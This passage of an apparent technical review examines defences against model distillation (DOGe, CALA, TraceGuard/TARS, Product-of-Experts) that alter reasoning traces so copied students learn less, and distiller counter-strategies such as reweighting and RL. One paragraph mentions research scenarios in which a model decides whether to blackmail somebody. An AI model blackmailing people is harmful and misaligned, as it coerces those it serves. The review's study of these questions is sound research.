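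They trained the last layer for 100 steps on GSM8K problems, using one proxy. The defended 7B teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. It lost 2.4 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 0.1 on CommonsenseQA. The table shows how far scores fell for students with about one billion weights.

| Student of the 7B teacher | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
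| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

With an 8B Qwen3 teacher, the same students lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points. Scores fell on ARC and CommonsenseQA even though the defensive training used only maths problems.

It isn't clear what baseline these falls are measured from. In one description of the experiment, the baseline is students trained on the undefended teacher's traces, in which case the students may still have gained from distillation. In another, it is the original students before any distillation, which would mean that DOGe leaves every student worse than it started.

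Others have had less success with the method. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DOGe lowered the small students' accuracy by at most 6 points. Dao and colleagues ran the official code on their own 7B teacher and tuned the main settings. Some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% accuracy. The usable ones scored between 82.9% and 86.9%, and their students scored between 55.0% and 57.0%, slightly below the 57.5% that students reached with ordinary traces. The larger student may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference from the original results.

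The collapses are less surprising given how sensitive DOGe is to $\beta$. Li, Tan and colleagues got only modest protection at $1\times10^{-5}$ and chose $3\times10^{-5}$ as the default. At $1\times10^{-4}$, the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to almost zero.

A likely reason is that the KL divergence has no upper limit. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the proxy gives it 0.3, that token adds $0.5\ln(0.5/0.3)\approx0.26$ to the divergence. If the proxy gives it 0.0001 instead, the token adds about 4.3. The objective therefore rewards the teacher most for words that make no sense in context, and only the first term of the loss discourages them.

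Li, Tan and colleagues show one such failure, which they call rare. The defended teacher mixes languages and inserts disruptive words, though it still answers correctly. In their successful example, the trace stays coherent but contains more expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks.

They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to judge whether traces sounded natural. It labelled 22% unnatural on GSM8K, 31% on MATH, 19% on ARC and 28% on CommonsenseQA. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the changes are imperceptible, but they didn't compare these traces with undefended ones. The judge's instructions also listed wordiness and redundant checking as possible signs of an unnatural trace, though both are common in ordinary reasoning models. The figures are hard to interpret because the sample supposedly had 30 traces per test, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole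 number out of 30.

DOGe has the practical advantage that its defence is part of the teacher's weights, so it adds no computation to each answer. Li, Tan and colleagues suggest that a developer could even use it to protect a model whose weights it publishes. This seems optimistic, since DOGe changes only the last layer, which anyone with the weights could retrain.

### Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters

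The method that Dao and colleagues propose, Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters (CALA), also moves the work to training, but it tries to limit the nonsense. It leaves the teacher completely unchanged and adds a small network, the adapter, beside the last layer. If $\tilde z_t$ stands for the teacher's usual scores and $h_t$ for its internal state, the new scores are

$$z_t=\tilde z_t+\delta\,A(h_t),$$

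where $A$ is the adapter and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\delta$ to 0 restores the original teacher, so the provider can strengthen or weaken the defence without further training.

As in antidistillation sampling, the training signal comes from a slightly worsened proxy. For each group of the teacher's traces, the defender moves the proxy's weights a small distance in the direction that raises its loss on those traces. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, but only among the proxy's 50 most probable tokens, and mainly at positions where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. A word like "piston" in a sum about milk will rarely be among those 50, so training does not directly push the adapter to promote it.

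A second objective keeps the new probabilities close to the original teacher's and compatible with the predictions of one of the teacher's middle layers. Dao and colleagues expect this compatibility to favour fluent text.

The "conflict" in the name is between these two objectives. Let $g_u$ be the gradient for preserving the teacher and $g_a$ the gradient for harming the student. With a fixed weight on $g_a$, a step that preserves the teacher may undo the defence. CALA instead uses

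$$g=g_u+\mu\,g_a,\qquad \mu=\max\left(0,\;\kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right),$$

with $\kappa=0.5$. The fraction measures how much of the defensive direction $g_u$ already contains.

Suppose the defensive direction is $g_a=(1,0)$ and the direction that preserves the teacher is $g_u=(-0.8,1)$. The first number in $g_u$ is negative, so following $g_u$ alone would weaken the defence. Adding $g_a$ with a fixed weight of 0.5 would give $(-0.3,1)$, which still weakens it. CALA calculates a weight of $\mu=0.5+0.8=1.3$ and gets $(0.5,1)$, which strengthens it. If $g_u$ were $(0.7,1)$, it would already contain enough of the defensive direction, so $\mu$ would be zero and the step would follow $g_u$. Dao and colleagues prove that, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, CALA's correction is the smallest that guarantees the required progress on the defence for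 a very small step.

The adapter was trained on 6,800 maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy. The table gives GSM8K results averaged over three runs with Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Without distillation, the student scores 43.5%.

| Method, from weakest to strongest setting | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Fluency (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 0.9 | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
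| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1.5 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| Antidistillation sampling 1 | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| Antidistillation sampling 2 | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling 3 | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling 4 | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| CALA 1 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| CALA 2 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| CALA 3 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| CALA 4 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

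CALA gives a slightly better trade-off than antidistillation sampling. At similar teacher accuracy, its students score 3 to 4.5 points lower at the first three settings. At the strongest setting, scores vary too much between runs to separate the two methods. Interpolation suggests that CALA pushes the student below its undistilled baseline when the teacher's accuracy is about 74%, some 15 points below normal. At the weakest setting, where customers notice almost no difference, the student keeps about 90% of its gain from distillation.

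The difference in fluency is much larger. With the teacher near 80%, CALA's traces average 87.5 and those from antidistillation sampling average 64.5. Part of this gap may come from how Dao and colleagues generated the traces. They sampled CALA's tokens from only the 50 most probable ones, which by itself removes many irrelevant words, and they don't mention doing the same for antidistillation sampling.

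CALA also has its own strange failures. One trace begins "absurd first, I'll calculate". At the strongest setting, another consists of about 1,000 blank lines followed by a wrong answer, and a provider could blank out the trace without training an adapter.

Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning, so Dao and colleagues checked 100 traces by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one. At a teacher accuracy of about 79%, 36 of CALA's 50 traces were correct, complete and consistent with their answers, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.33$). They didn't check any undefended traces, so we can't tell how many of the faulty traces were caused by the defences.

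The evidence that the conflict rule itself helps is also weaker than it looks. In a single run with the teacher near 65%, the student scored 34.2% with the full method and 42.0% without the rule. But the full method averaged 39.2% over three runs at the same setting, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so most of the apparent advantage may come from one lucky run.

On the other two tests, no setting of either method brought the student down to its undistilled baseline. On MATH, ordinary traces raised the student only from 9.7% to about 14%, so there was little gain to prevent. On MMLU, ordinary traces raised it from 25.6% to about 51%, and CALA's strongest setting still left it at 47.0%. Since guessing gives 25% on MMLU, much of the student's gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, which is hard to keep out of the teacher's traces.

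### Computation and the choice of proxy

Antidistillation sampling is the only one of the three methods that runs the proxy while customers wait. Savani and colleagues estimate that two passes through a proxy half the teacher's size double the computation. A smaller proxy would reduce the overhead. Dao and colleagues measured the overhead for a batch of 64 problems on one graphics processor.

| Teacher | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
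|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 20.1 GB |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 39.3 GB |
| CALA | 31.5 s | 708.3 | 20.2 GB |

Antidistillation sampling took 3.5 times as long as the undefended teacher, although it generated tokens at more than half the speed. It must therefore have written about twice as many tokens, possibly because some traces repeated a word until they reached the length limit. Such nonsense annoys readers and adds to the provider's computing costs.

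DOGe would run as fast as the undefended teacher, but changing the strength of the defense requires retraining the last layer. With the other two methods, the provider can change $\lambda$ or $\delta$ for each request, and could use a stronger defense for suspected distillers than for other customers.

All three methods depend on the proxy resembling the distiller's student in relevant ways. The usual evidence that the match needn't be close is that defences built with a Qwen proxy also harm Llama students. Savani and colleagues got broadly similar results when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the same family. Li, Tan and colleagues found that adding another proxy changed DOGe's results by less than one point, and Dao and colleagues got a similar trade-off after doubling the size of CALA's proxy. But the proxies in DOGe and CALA share the teacher's vocabulary, and using a proxy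 with a different vocabulary would require an extra step to match the tokens.

Dao and colleagues' experiments with other students were less reassuring. At the strongest setting, where the teacher scored about 65%, a Gemma student scored 21.5% after CALA and 29.7% after antidistillation sampling. A Qwen2.5-3B student instead scored higher after CALA (67.7%) than after antidistillation sampling (54.3%).

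Qwen2.5-3B was also the proxy for antidistillation sampling, so in that test the defender's proxy was the same model as the distiller's student. This may be why the method did so much better there, but a real defender can't count on such a match. CALA's proxy was a smaller model from the same family. After SFT alone, the Qwen student trained on CALA's traces was slightly more accurate than the defended teacher, and a distiller could still add RL.

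## Is changing a few key sentences enough?

The methods described so far can change text anywhere in a trace, which gives a distiller many chances to notice. A distiller who recognises altered traces can discard them, ask the same questions again or go to another provider, and honest customers may stop trusting a model whose reasoning reads oddly. *Protecting the Trace* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detectability as a constraint on the defence, deleting only the sentences that seem to steer the teacher's reasoning most and leaving the answer and the rest of the trace unchanged.

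*Hiding in Plain Sight* was first titled *Protecting the Trace*. The April 2026 version calls the method TraceGuard, as does the abstract of *Protecting the Trace* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. The October version calls it Thought Anchor Removals (TARS). The method still deletes sentences, but Hartman and colleagues replaced the theory behind it and expanded the experiments from one teacher and three students to two teachers (7B and 12B), four students and three benchmarks.

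### A game in which the defender moves first

Hartman and colleagues describe antidistillation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The defender releases a set of altered traces $\tilde D$, and the distiller trains the best student it can on them. Since the defender doesn't know which kind of student that will be, it prepares for the one that copes best:

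$$\tilde D^*=\arg\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\;\inf_{\mathcal H\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(h^*_{\mathcal H}(\tilde D);x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of possible student designs, $h^*_{\mathcal H}(\tilde D)$ is the best student of design $\mathcal H$ that training on the altered traces can produce, and $\mathcal L$ is its loss on a new problem $x$. The set $\mathcal B$ contains the alterations the defender allows, usually those within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original traces. This distance can measure both how much accuracy the teacher loses and how noticeable the change is.

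Suppose there are two possible students and two possible alterations. The first alteration leaves student A with an error rate of 70% and student B with 40%, while the second leaves them with 55% and 50%. The defender should choose the second, because it guarantees an error rate of at least 50%. But if the defender is 90% sure that the distiller has student A, it may prefer the first, because its expected error rate is 67%, compared with 54.5% for the second.

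Antidistillation sampling and DOGe both fit this framework, with different choices of $\mathcal B$. But the guarantee applies only to the best alteration in $\mathcal B$, and finding it would require training every possible student on every candidate alteration. TraceGuard doesn't attempt this, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The distiller in the game also trains on whatever it receives, whereas real distillers filter traces and request new ones, which is the reason for wanting a hidden defence.

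### Sentences that steer a trace

Hartman and colleagues choose which sentences to delete using an idea from research on how models reason. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives that name to sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. The paper studies DeepSeek's distilled 14B Qwen model on ten hard maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

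To measure the influence of a sentence $S_i$, they cut the trace just before it and had the model write 100 new continuations. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Some of the new continuations start with a sentence $T_i$ that means much the same as $S_i$, so they counted only those where the meaning differs (written $T_i\not\approx S_i$):

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big).$$

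$A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer without it. If removing the sentence doesn't change the distribution of answers, its importance is zero.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading zero in the binary form doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, it switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Earlier researchers often measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model there and making it answer immediately. That method misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, which sets out the conversion but doesn't yet contain the result.

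Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had more influence than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues explain that an earlier decision often makes a calculation inevitable. But plans and expressions of doubt together make up about 30% of all sentences in the traces.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would mean about 14,000 new solutions per trace. Bogdan and colleagues tried a measure that takes less compute, based on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence gets from these heads correlates only weakly with its influence on later sentences (0.22 on average), so the two measures will often pick different anchors.

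A model can also restate the content of a removed sentence later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content no longer came back, and called the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience. They did this mainly for test scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail somebody. In those scenarios, the original measure gave all types of sentence similar importance, but plans had more influence than most other types when the researchers considered only continuations in which the content was completely absent. A defender who deletes a plan may therefore have to look for other places in the trace where the same idea appears.

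All these measures are about what the teacher would have written without the sentence. TARS deletes the sentence after the teacher has finished, so the student can still learn everything that followed from it. Hartman and colleagues argue that anchors also matter in training because gradients are largest at the most informative tokens. But as with the gradient argument for PART, a large gradient doesn't show that the student learns maths from that token.

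### Deleting an anchor

A straight fence is 30 metres long and has a post every 5 metres. How many posts does it need? A teacher might write:

> (1) The fence is 30 m long, with a post every 5 m. (2) 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so it needs 6 posts. (3) Wait, that counts the gaps. (4) There is a post at both ends, so 6 + 1 = 7. (5) Check: posts at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m make 7.
>
> Answer: 7

Suppose that 90% of continuations that keep sentence 3 end in 7 and the rest in 6, while only 40% end in 7 when a different sentence takes its place. The importance of sentence 3 is then $0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.1)\approx0.75$. If 99% end in 7 with sentence 5 and 98% without it, the importance of sentence 5 is only about 0.004. The defender deletes sentence 3 and keeps the answer:

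> The fence is 30 m long, with a post every 5 m. 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so it needs 6 posts. There is a post at both ends, so 6 + 1 = 7. Check: posts at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m make 7.
>
> Answer: 7

TraceGuard skips the scoring and deletes the first $k$ sentences that open with "Wait", "Hold on", "Alternatively" or a similar marker. This takes almost no computation and needs neither a proxy student nor the teacher's weights. Hartman and colleagues say that such sentences tend to be thought anchors, but call this assumption the method's key limitation.

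In a separate analysis, they used receiver heads to find the ten strongest anchors in each of 100 correct traces. The most common type was calculation, which seems to contradict Bogdan and colleagues' finding that receiver heads attend very little to calculations. Calculations may be the most common type partly because traces contain so many of them, and probably also because Hartman and colleagues labelled sentences by keyword and counted every sentence without a keyword as a calculation. If many anchors really are calculations, a search for "Wait" will miss them, and a method that finds and deletes them will remove arithmetic that readers need.

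### How well the deletions hide

The April version uses a calculation about random noise to support making small changes. If the defender adds noise of total variance $\sigma^2$ to the teacher's scores at each of $k$ positions, the expected KL divergence from the teacher's normal output is at most $k\sigma^2/2$. Altering fewer tokens therefore lowers the upper bound on detectability. But the result doesn't apply to TraceGuard, which deletes whole sentences and adds no noise.

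The October version deals with deletion directly. Hartman and colleagues assume that each token depends only on the $m$ tokens before it, and that every possible token always has a probability of at least $\gamma$. A cut can then disturb only the $m$ tokens after it, and each of those adds at most $\ln(1/\gamma)$ to the divergence. With $k$ cuts,

$$\mathrm{KL}\le k\,m\ln(1/\gamma).$$

The length of the deleted passages doesn't matter, because the shortened trace is compared with normal text of the same length. But a reasoning model can draw on anything it has written, so $m$ has to be large. With ten cuts, $m=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=10^{-6}$, the limit is about 138,000, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is even higher when the defender chooses cuts by their content, as TARS does.

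Hartman and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rate the coherence and naturalness of 32 traces from 1 to 10. The originals averaged 9.56, TraceGuard's traces 7.31 and those from antidistillation sampling 3.09. TraceGuard did much better than antidistillation sampling, but its traces still scored more than two points below the originals. Gemini's task was easier than a distiller's, because it was given each altered trace beside the original, with labels showing which was which.

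Two other measures compare the vocabulary and meaning of each altered trace with those of the original. A distiller never sees the original, so these measures show how much the defender changed but are little help in judging whether anyone would notice.

The October version also gives statistics for traces on 2,470 problems from MATH, with the 7B teacher.

| | Undefended | TARS, up to 10 deletions | Antidistillation sampling |
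|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 1,307 | 1,024 | 1,535 |
| Degenerate traces, e.g. one token repeated (%) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 59.5 |
| Compressed size ÷ original size | 0.382 | 0.509 | 0.220 |
| Traces with a correct answer (%) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 36.3 |

TARS avoids the repetition that reveals antidistillation sampling, and the teacher loses no accuracy. But ten deletions remove 22% of the average trace, which is more than "a few key sentences" suggests. A distiller could also check how well the traces compress. Ordinary compression software shrinks the undefended traces to 38% of their size but TARS's traces only to 51%. These are averages, so it's unclear how reliably this check would identify a single trace.

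Counting words may be an even simpler test, as it is for PART, because TraceGuard also removes many uses of "Wait". Replacing an anchor might be less noticeable than deleting it. Macar and colleagues found that sentences the model itself wrote at that point in the trace fit more naturally than sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere. A defender could have the teacher write several alternatives and choose one that looks harmless, but this would take more computation than deletion.

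### How much students lose

In April, Hartman and colleagues trained three student models on MATH traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model, which solved 73.8% of the problems. With clean traces, Llama-3.2-3B reached 20.9% accuracy, Gemma 3 1B 20.1% and Llama-3.2-1B 7.78%. The researchers then deleted up to 10, 20 or 50 tokens per trace. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 1B lost more accuracy with more deletions, but each further deletion did less harm. Llama-3.2-1B showed no such trend, probably because it had learned so little from the clean traces.

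Deleting random sentences did much less damage to the 3B student. This is the best evidence for the method because it suggests that the targeted sentences matter more than others and that shorter traces aren't the only cause of the harm. It doesn't show that the targeted sentences matter because they are thought anchors, since sentences that open with "Wait" differ from random ones in style as well as influence.

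The wider tests in October were less encouraging. Student accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not fall, and Llama-3.2-1B again showed no drop on MATH. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' optimised instruction lowered student scores on MMLU-Pro by 4 to 13 points. Hartman and colleagues present most of their student scores in charts, which makes exact comparisons difficult.

Figures are available for one direct comparison between TARS and antidistillation sampling, which used the 7B teacher and a Gemma 3 1B student on MATH. The student scored 9.8% after training on TARS's traces and 5.8% after training on those from antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling harmed the student more, but it also lowered the teacher's score by about 20 points, while TARS did not lower it.

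A shorter token limit could explain much of the difference between that 9.8% and the 20.1% that Gemma reached with clean traces in April. The October comparison limited the teacher to 2,048 tokens per solution, half the April limit, and about half of the undefended traces reached the lower limit. The two results therefore don't show that TARS halves a student's score.

Changing a few key sentences would probably not cause large losses in the student's performance. When Li and colleagues altered a third of the steps at random, their student kept most of its gain. TARS selects sentences more carefully but removes less text, and it leaves most of the worked steps in their original order.

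### Is the trace still complete?

Hartman and colleagues argue that the surrounding text still flows logically because the deleted sentences are reflections on the reasoning. But in the fence example, the shortened trace gives the number of posts as 6 and then as 7, without the sentence that withdrew the first number. A reader can work out which number is right because the correction comes next. In a long solution, a wrong result might stand for dozens of lines before the right one appears, and the reader would have no indication of which one had been withdrawn.

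TraceGuard also deletes the whole sentence, whatever comes after the first word. If the teacher writes "Wait, there is a post at both ends, so 6 + 1 = 7", it deletes the correct calculation along with the doubt. TraceGuard doesn't mark its cuts, so a customer may blame the model for a gap that the provider created.

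## Do these defences survive a distiller who adapts or trains further?

Nearly all the experiments so far assume a distiller who asks each question once, trains a student on every trace with SFT, and then stops. A company that collects millions of exchanges would probably do more. It can clean up the traces, favour the better ones, ask the questions again, or continue training with RL.

Security research has shown that a defence can stop existing attacks but fail once an attacker adapts to it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way of training image classifiers to resist images that an attacker has altered to fool them. They called it defensive distillation, though it didn't involve copying someone else's model. On one network, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than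 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a defended network on 96.4% of images.

### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying the distiller. They describe a distiller by its query budget $Q$ (how many times it can call the teacher), its data budget $D$ (how many different questions it has) and an interface profile. The profile covers what the API lets customers send, what the provider does to the output, and what customers get back. They set no budget for computation on the distiller's own machines, because the provider can't limit it.

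Most experiments set $Q=D$, but different things limit the two budgets. Good questions take effort to write, while the number of queries depends on money, rate limits and how many accounts the distiller can open. A distiller with 10,000 questions and 30,000 queries can ask each question three times or concentrate its queries on the most valuable ones.

Libon and colleagues suggest basing the budgets on the distiller's next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. They also propose a "matched-utility budget" for defences that make the teacher less accurate. Honest customers have to ask again when the teacher gets something wrong, so a fair test should allow the distiller as many queries as those customers need. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on every question, a customer needs $1/0.7\approx1.43$ queries per question on average, and a distiller with 5,231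 questions gets about 7,500 queries. However, this assumes that customers can recognise a wrong answer. The answers to benchmark problems are public, but a customer with a new problem may not know that the teacher has failed.

"Broken" can also refer to different amounts of recovery. A student may do better than the defender hoped and still be worse than one trained on clean traces. What matters most to the distiller is the benefit

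$$B=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{student trained with the altered traces})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{best student without them}).$$

If the distiller would use RL anyway, the second term is the score of a student trained with RL alone, not the undistilled baseline.

Libon and colleagues applied their framework to antidistillation sampling, using the same models and GSM8K problems as Savani and colleagues. They tested five strengths of the defence, all of which kept the teacher at least 70% accurate. In the original kind of test, the stronger settings pushed the student below its undistilled baseline. A simple automatic clean-up of the collected text lifted the student above that baseline at all five strengths, without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. At the three weakest strengths, using twice as many queries as questions brought the student almost level with one trained on ordinary traces.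 At the two strongest, the matched-utility budget had much the same effect. An optional API feature that some providers offer added about another five points.

These results weaken the case for antidistillation sampling, but they don't necessarily apply to other methods. At high strengths, antidistillation sampling leaves conspicuous junk in the traces, unlike PART and TARS, and this makes the damage unusually easy to find and remove.

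### The distillation game

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) assumes an even less ambitious distiller, which only decides how much weight each trace gets in training. It asks no further questions and does not change the text of the traces.

Their model has three probability distributions over a teacher's possible outputs $y$ to a question $x$. The undefended teacher has the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the defended teacher has $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is what the student effectively trains on after the distiller has weighted the traces. A value function $v(x,y)$ measures how much an output helps the student. The defender tries to minimise the average value and the distiller tries to maximise it:

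$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb E[v(x,y)],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\|\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho,$$

where the expectation is under $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ and the divergences are averages over questions. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the defended teacher close to its normal behaviour, and $\rho$ limits how selective the distiller can be. With $\rho=0$, the distiller is passive. It can never give weight to a trace that the teacher wouldn't release, because the divergence would then be infinite.

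If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v},\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}.$$

Suppose a teacher normally writes useful traces ($v=1$) and useless ones ($v=0$) equally often. A defender with $\lambda=2$ reduces the useful share to 12%. A distiller with $\eta=2$ gives each useful trace $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a useless one, which brings the useful share of the training back to 50%. But reweighting can't help if the distiller has no useful traces to reweight. With $\lambda=10$, only about one trace in 22,000 would be useful, so a distiller with 5,000 traces would probably have none.

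Antidistillation sampling fits the defender's formula if the value of an output is its estimated effect on a proxy student's loss. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy give to an output. The idea is that text the teacher finds much more likely than the proxy does probably contains a skill the proxy lacks. Substituting this value into the formula, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

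$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}.$$

This defence, called Product-of-Experts (PoE), multiplies the two models' probabilities token by token. Irrelevant words rarely appear, because a token must be reasonably likely under both models. But the teacher also makes some of the proxy's mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives the right number a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, while the proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With $\gamma=0.5$, the chance of writing the wrong number rises from 1% to about 8%.

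Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with the models that Savani and colleagues used, averaging three runs.

| Test | Traces | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Reweighting student (%) | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH | Ordinary | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
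| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers a passive student's score by 23 points but a reweighting student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowers the teacher's. PoE lowers the reweighting student's score by about 7 points and the teacher's by nearly 6. Neither trade-off is good for the provider. The MATH results point in the same direction, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

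Reweighting made almost no difference to students trained on ordinary traces, so its benefit seems to come from avoiding spoiled ones. Filtering out visibly faulty traces helped much less. In a follow-up experiment, it raised passive students' scores by only 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for PoE, and students that reweighted the unfiltered traces still scored 13 to 16 points higher. Reweighting also requires a separate set of examples that the distiller trusts, because it values each trace by its effect on the student's loss on those examples. Such examples are easy to find for school maths but may not exist for a skill that only the teacher has.

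Whether altered traces improve a student depends on its score before distillation, and published measurements of that score differ widely. Allouah and colleagues measured 0.76% on GSM8K for Llama-3.2-3B before distillation, while Dao and colleagues, who developed CALA, measured 43.5%. The near-zero score probably reflects a failure to answer in the expected format more than an inability to do the math. Compared with the 43.5% baseline, the passive student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling gets worse, while the reweighting student improves. Both improve greatly if the baseline is 0.76%.

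PoE's main advantages are its speed and its more readable traces. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each step, and PoE's traces received more high grades than those from antidistillation sampling. The grades agreed fairly well with human ratings of 30 traces. PoE was also less sensitive to the choice of proxy. When they replaced the 3B proxy with a 1.5B one and kept the same strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 78.0% with PoE and to 21.4% with antidistillation sampling. Providers would therefore have to retune antidistillation sampling whenever they changed the proxy.

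Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies, but PoE isn't the solution to that game. They derive PoE from the response to a fixed student, whereas a distiller can adapt by reweighting the traces.

### Paraphrasing and reweighting rewritten traces

Ma and colleagues tested their own method, trace rewriting with the optimised instruction, against two adaptations. In one test, the distiller paraphrased the traces before training. In the other, it used KPOD, a published training method that gives more weight to the informative steps within a trace. In both tests, the student performed even worse than it did after ordinary SFT on the rewritten traces.

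The paraphrasing result is weak evidence about what a current distiller could do. The paraphraser, Parrot, dates from 2021, before today's language models, and Ma and colleagues say that it tended to destroy the structure of the traces. In their watermarking experiments, students trained on watermarked traces normally did about as well as those trained on clean ones, but they did worse when Parrot had paraphrased the traces. Parrot therefore harms even traces that work well for training, so it is unsurprising that it failed to repair rewritten ones.

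Reweighting succeeded in the distillation game while KPOD failed, possibly because the two methods weight different things. KPOD emphasises steps within a trace, whereas the reweighting student favours whole traces that demonstrably help it. Antidistillation sampling is random, so it spoils some traces and leaves others nearly intact for that student to learn from. A rewriter that follows the same instruction every time may leave no good traces.

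Another, simpler explanation is that the rewriter seems to have returned little more than an answer in most cases, even though it was instructed to use dense technical language. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K training set that Ma and colleagues published, and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Of the 5,231 rewritten traces, 71.7% had at most five words.

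This probably explains why students trained on the rewritten GSM8K traces scored only 2 to 8 points higher than those trained on bare answers, since the two sets of training data are nearly the same. If the paraphrasing and KPOD tests also used these traces, there was hardly any text to paraphrase or reweight. Ma and colleagues took their encouraging ratings for coherence and readability from MATH traces, so those ratings don't show that the GSM8K traces were usable. The word count doesn't cover MATH, where students also learned much less from the rewritten traces, so the method may work differently there.

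### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A distiller can also accept a poor student model and train it further. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026), earlier evaluations of defences all stopped straight after distillation. The researchers first checked whether a distiller would have a reason to continue training. The table shows average scores on GSM8K and two tests of harder maths problems.

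| Student | Untrained (%) | Distillation only (%) | RL only (%) | Distillation, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Combining distillation with RL gave the best results for every student, so a distiller who can run RL has good reason to use it. But distillation added only 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone for the Qwen students, compared with 6 to 7 points for the other two.

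Javaheri and colleagues then applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. Their main experiment distilled a 1.5B Qwen teacher into the 0.5B Qwen student. Another used a 7B Qwen teacher and the 3B Llama student at the two weaker strengths.

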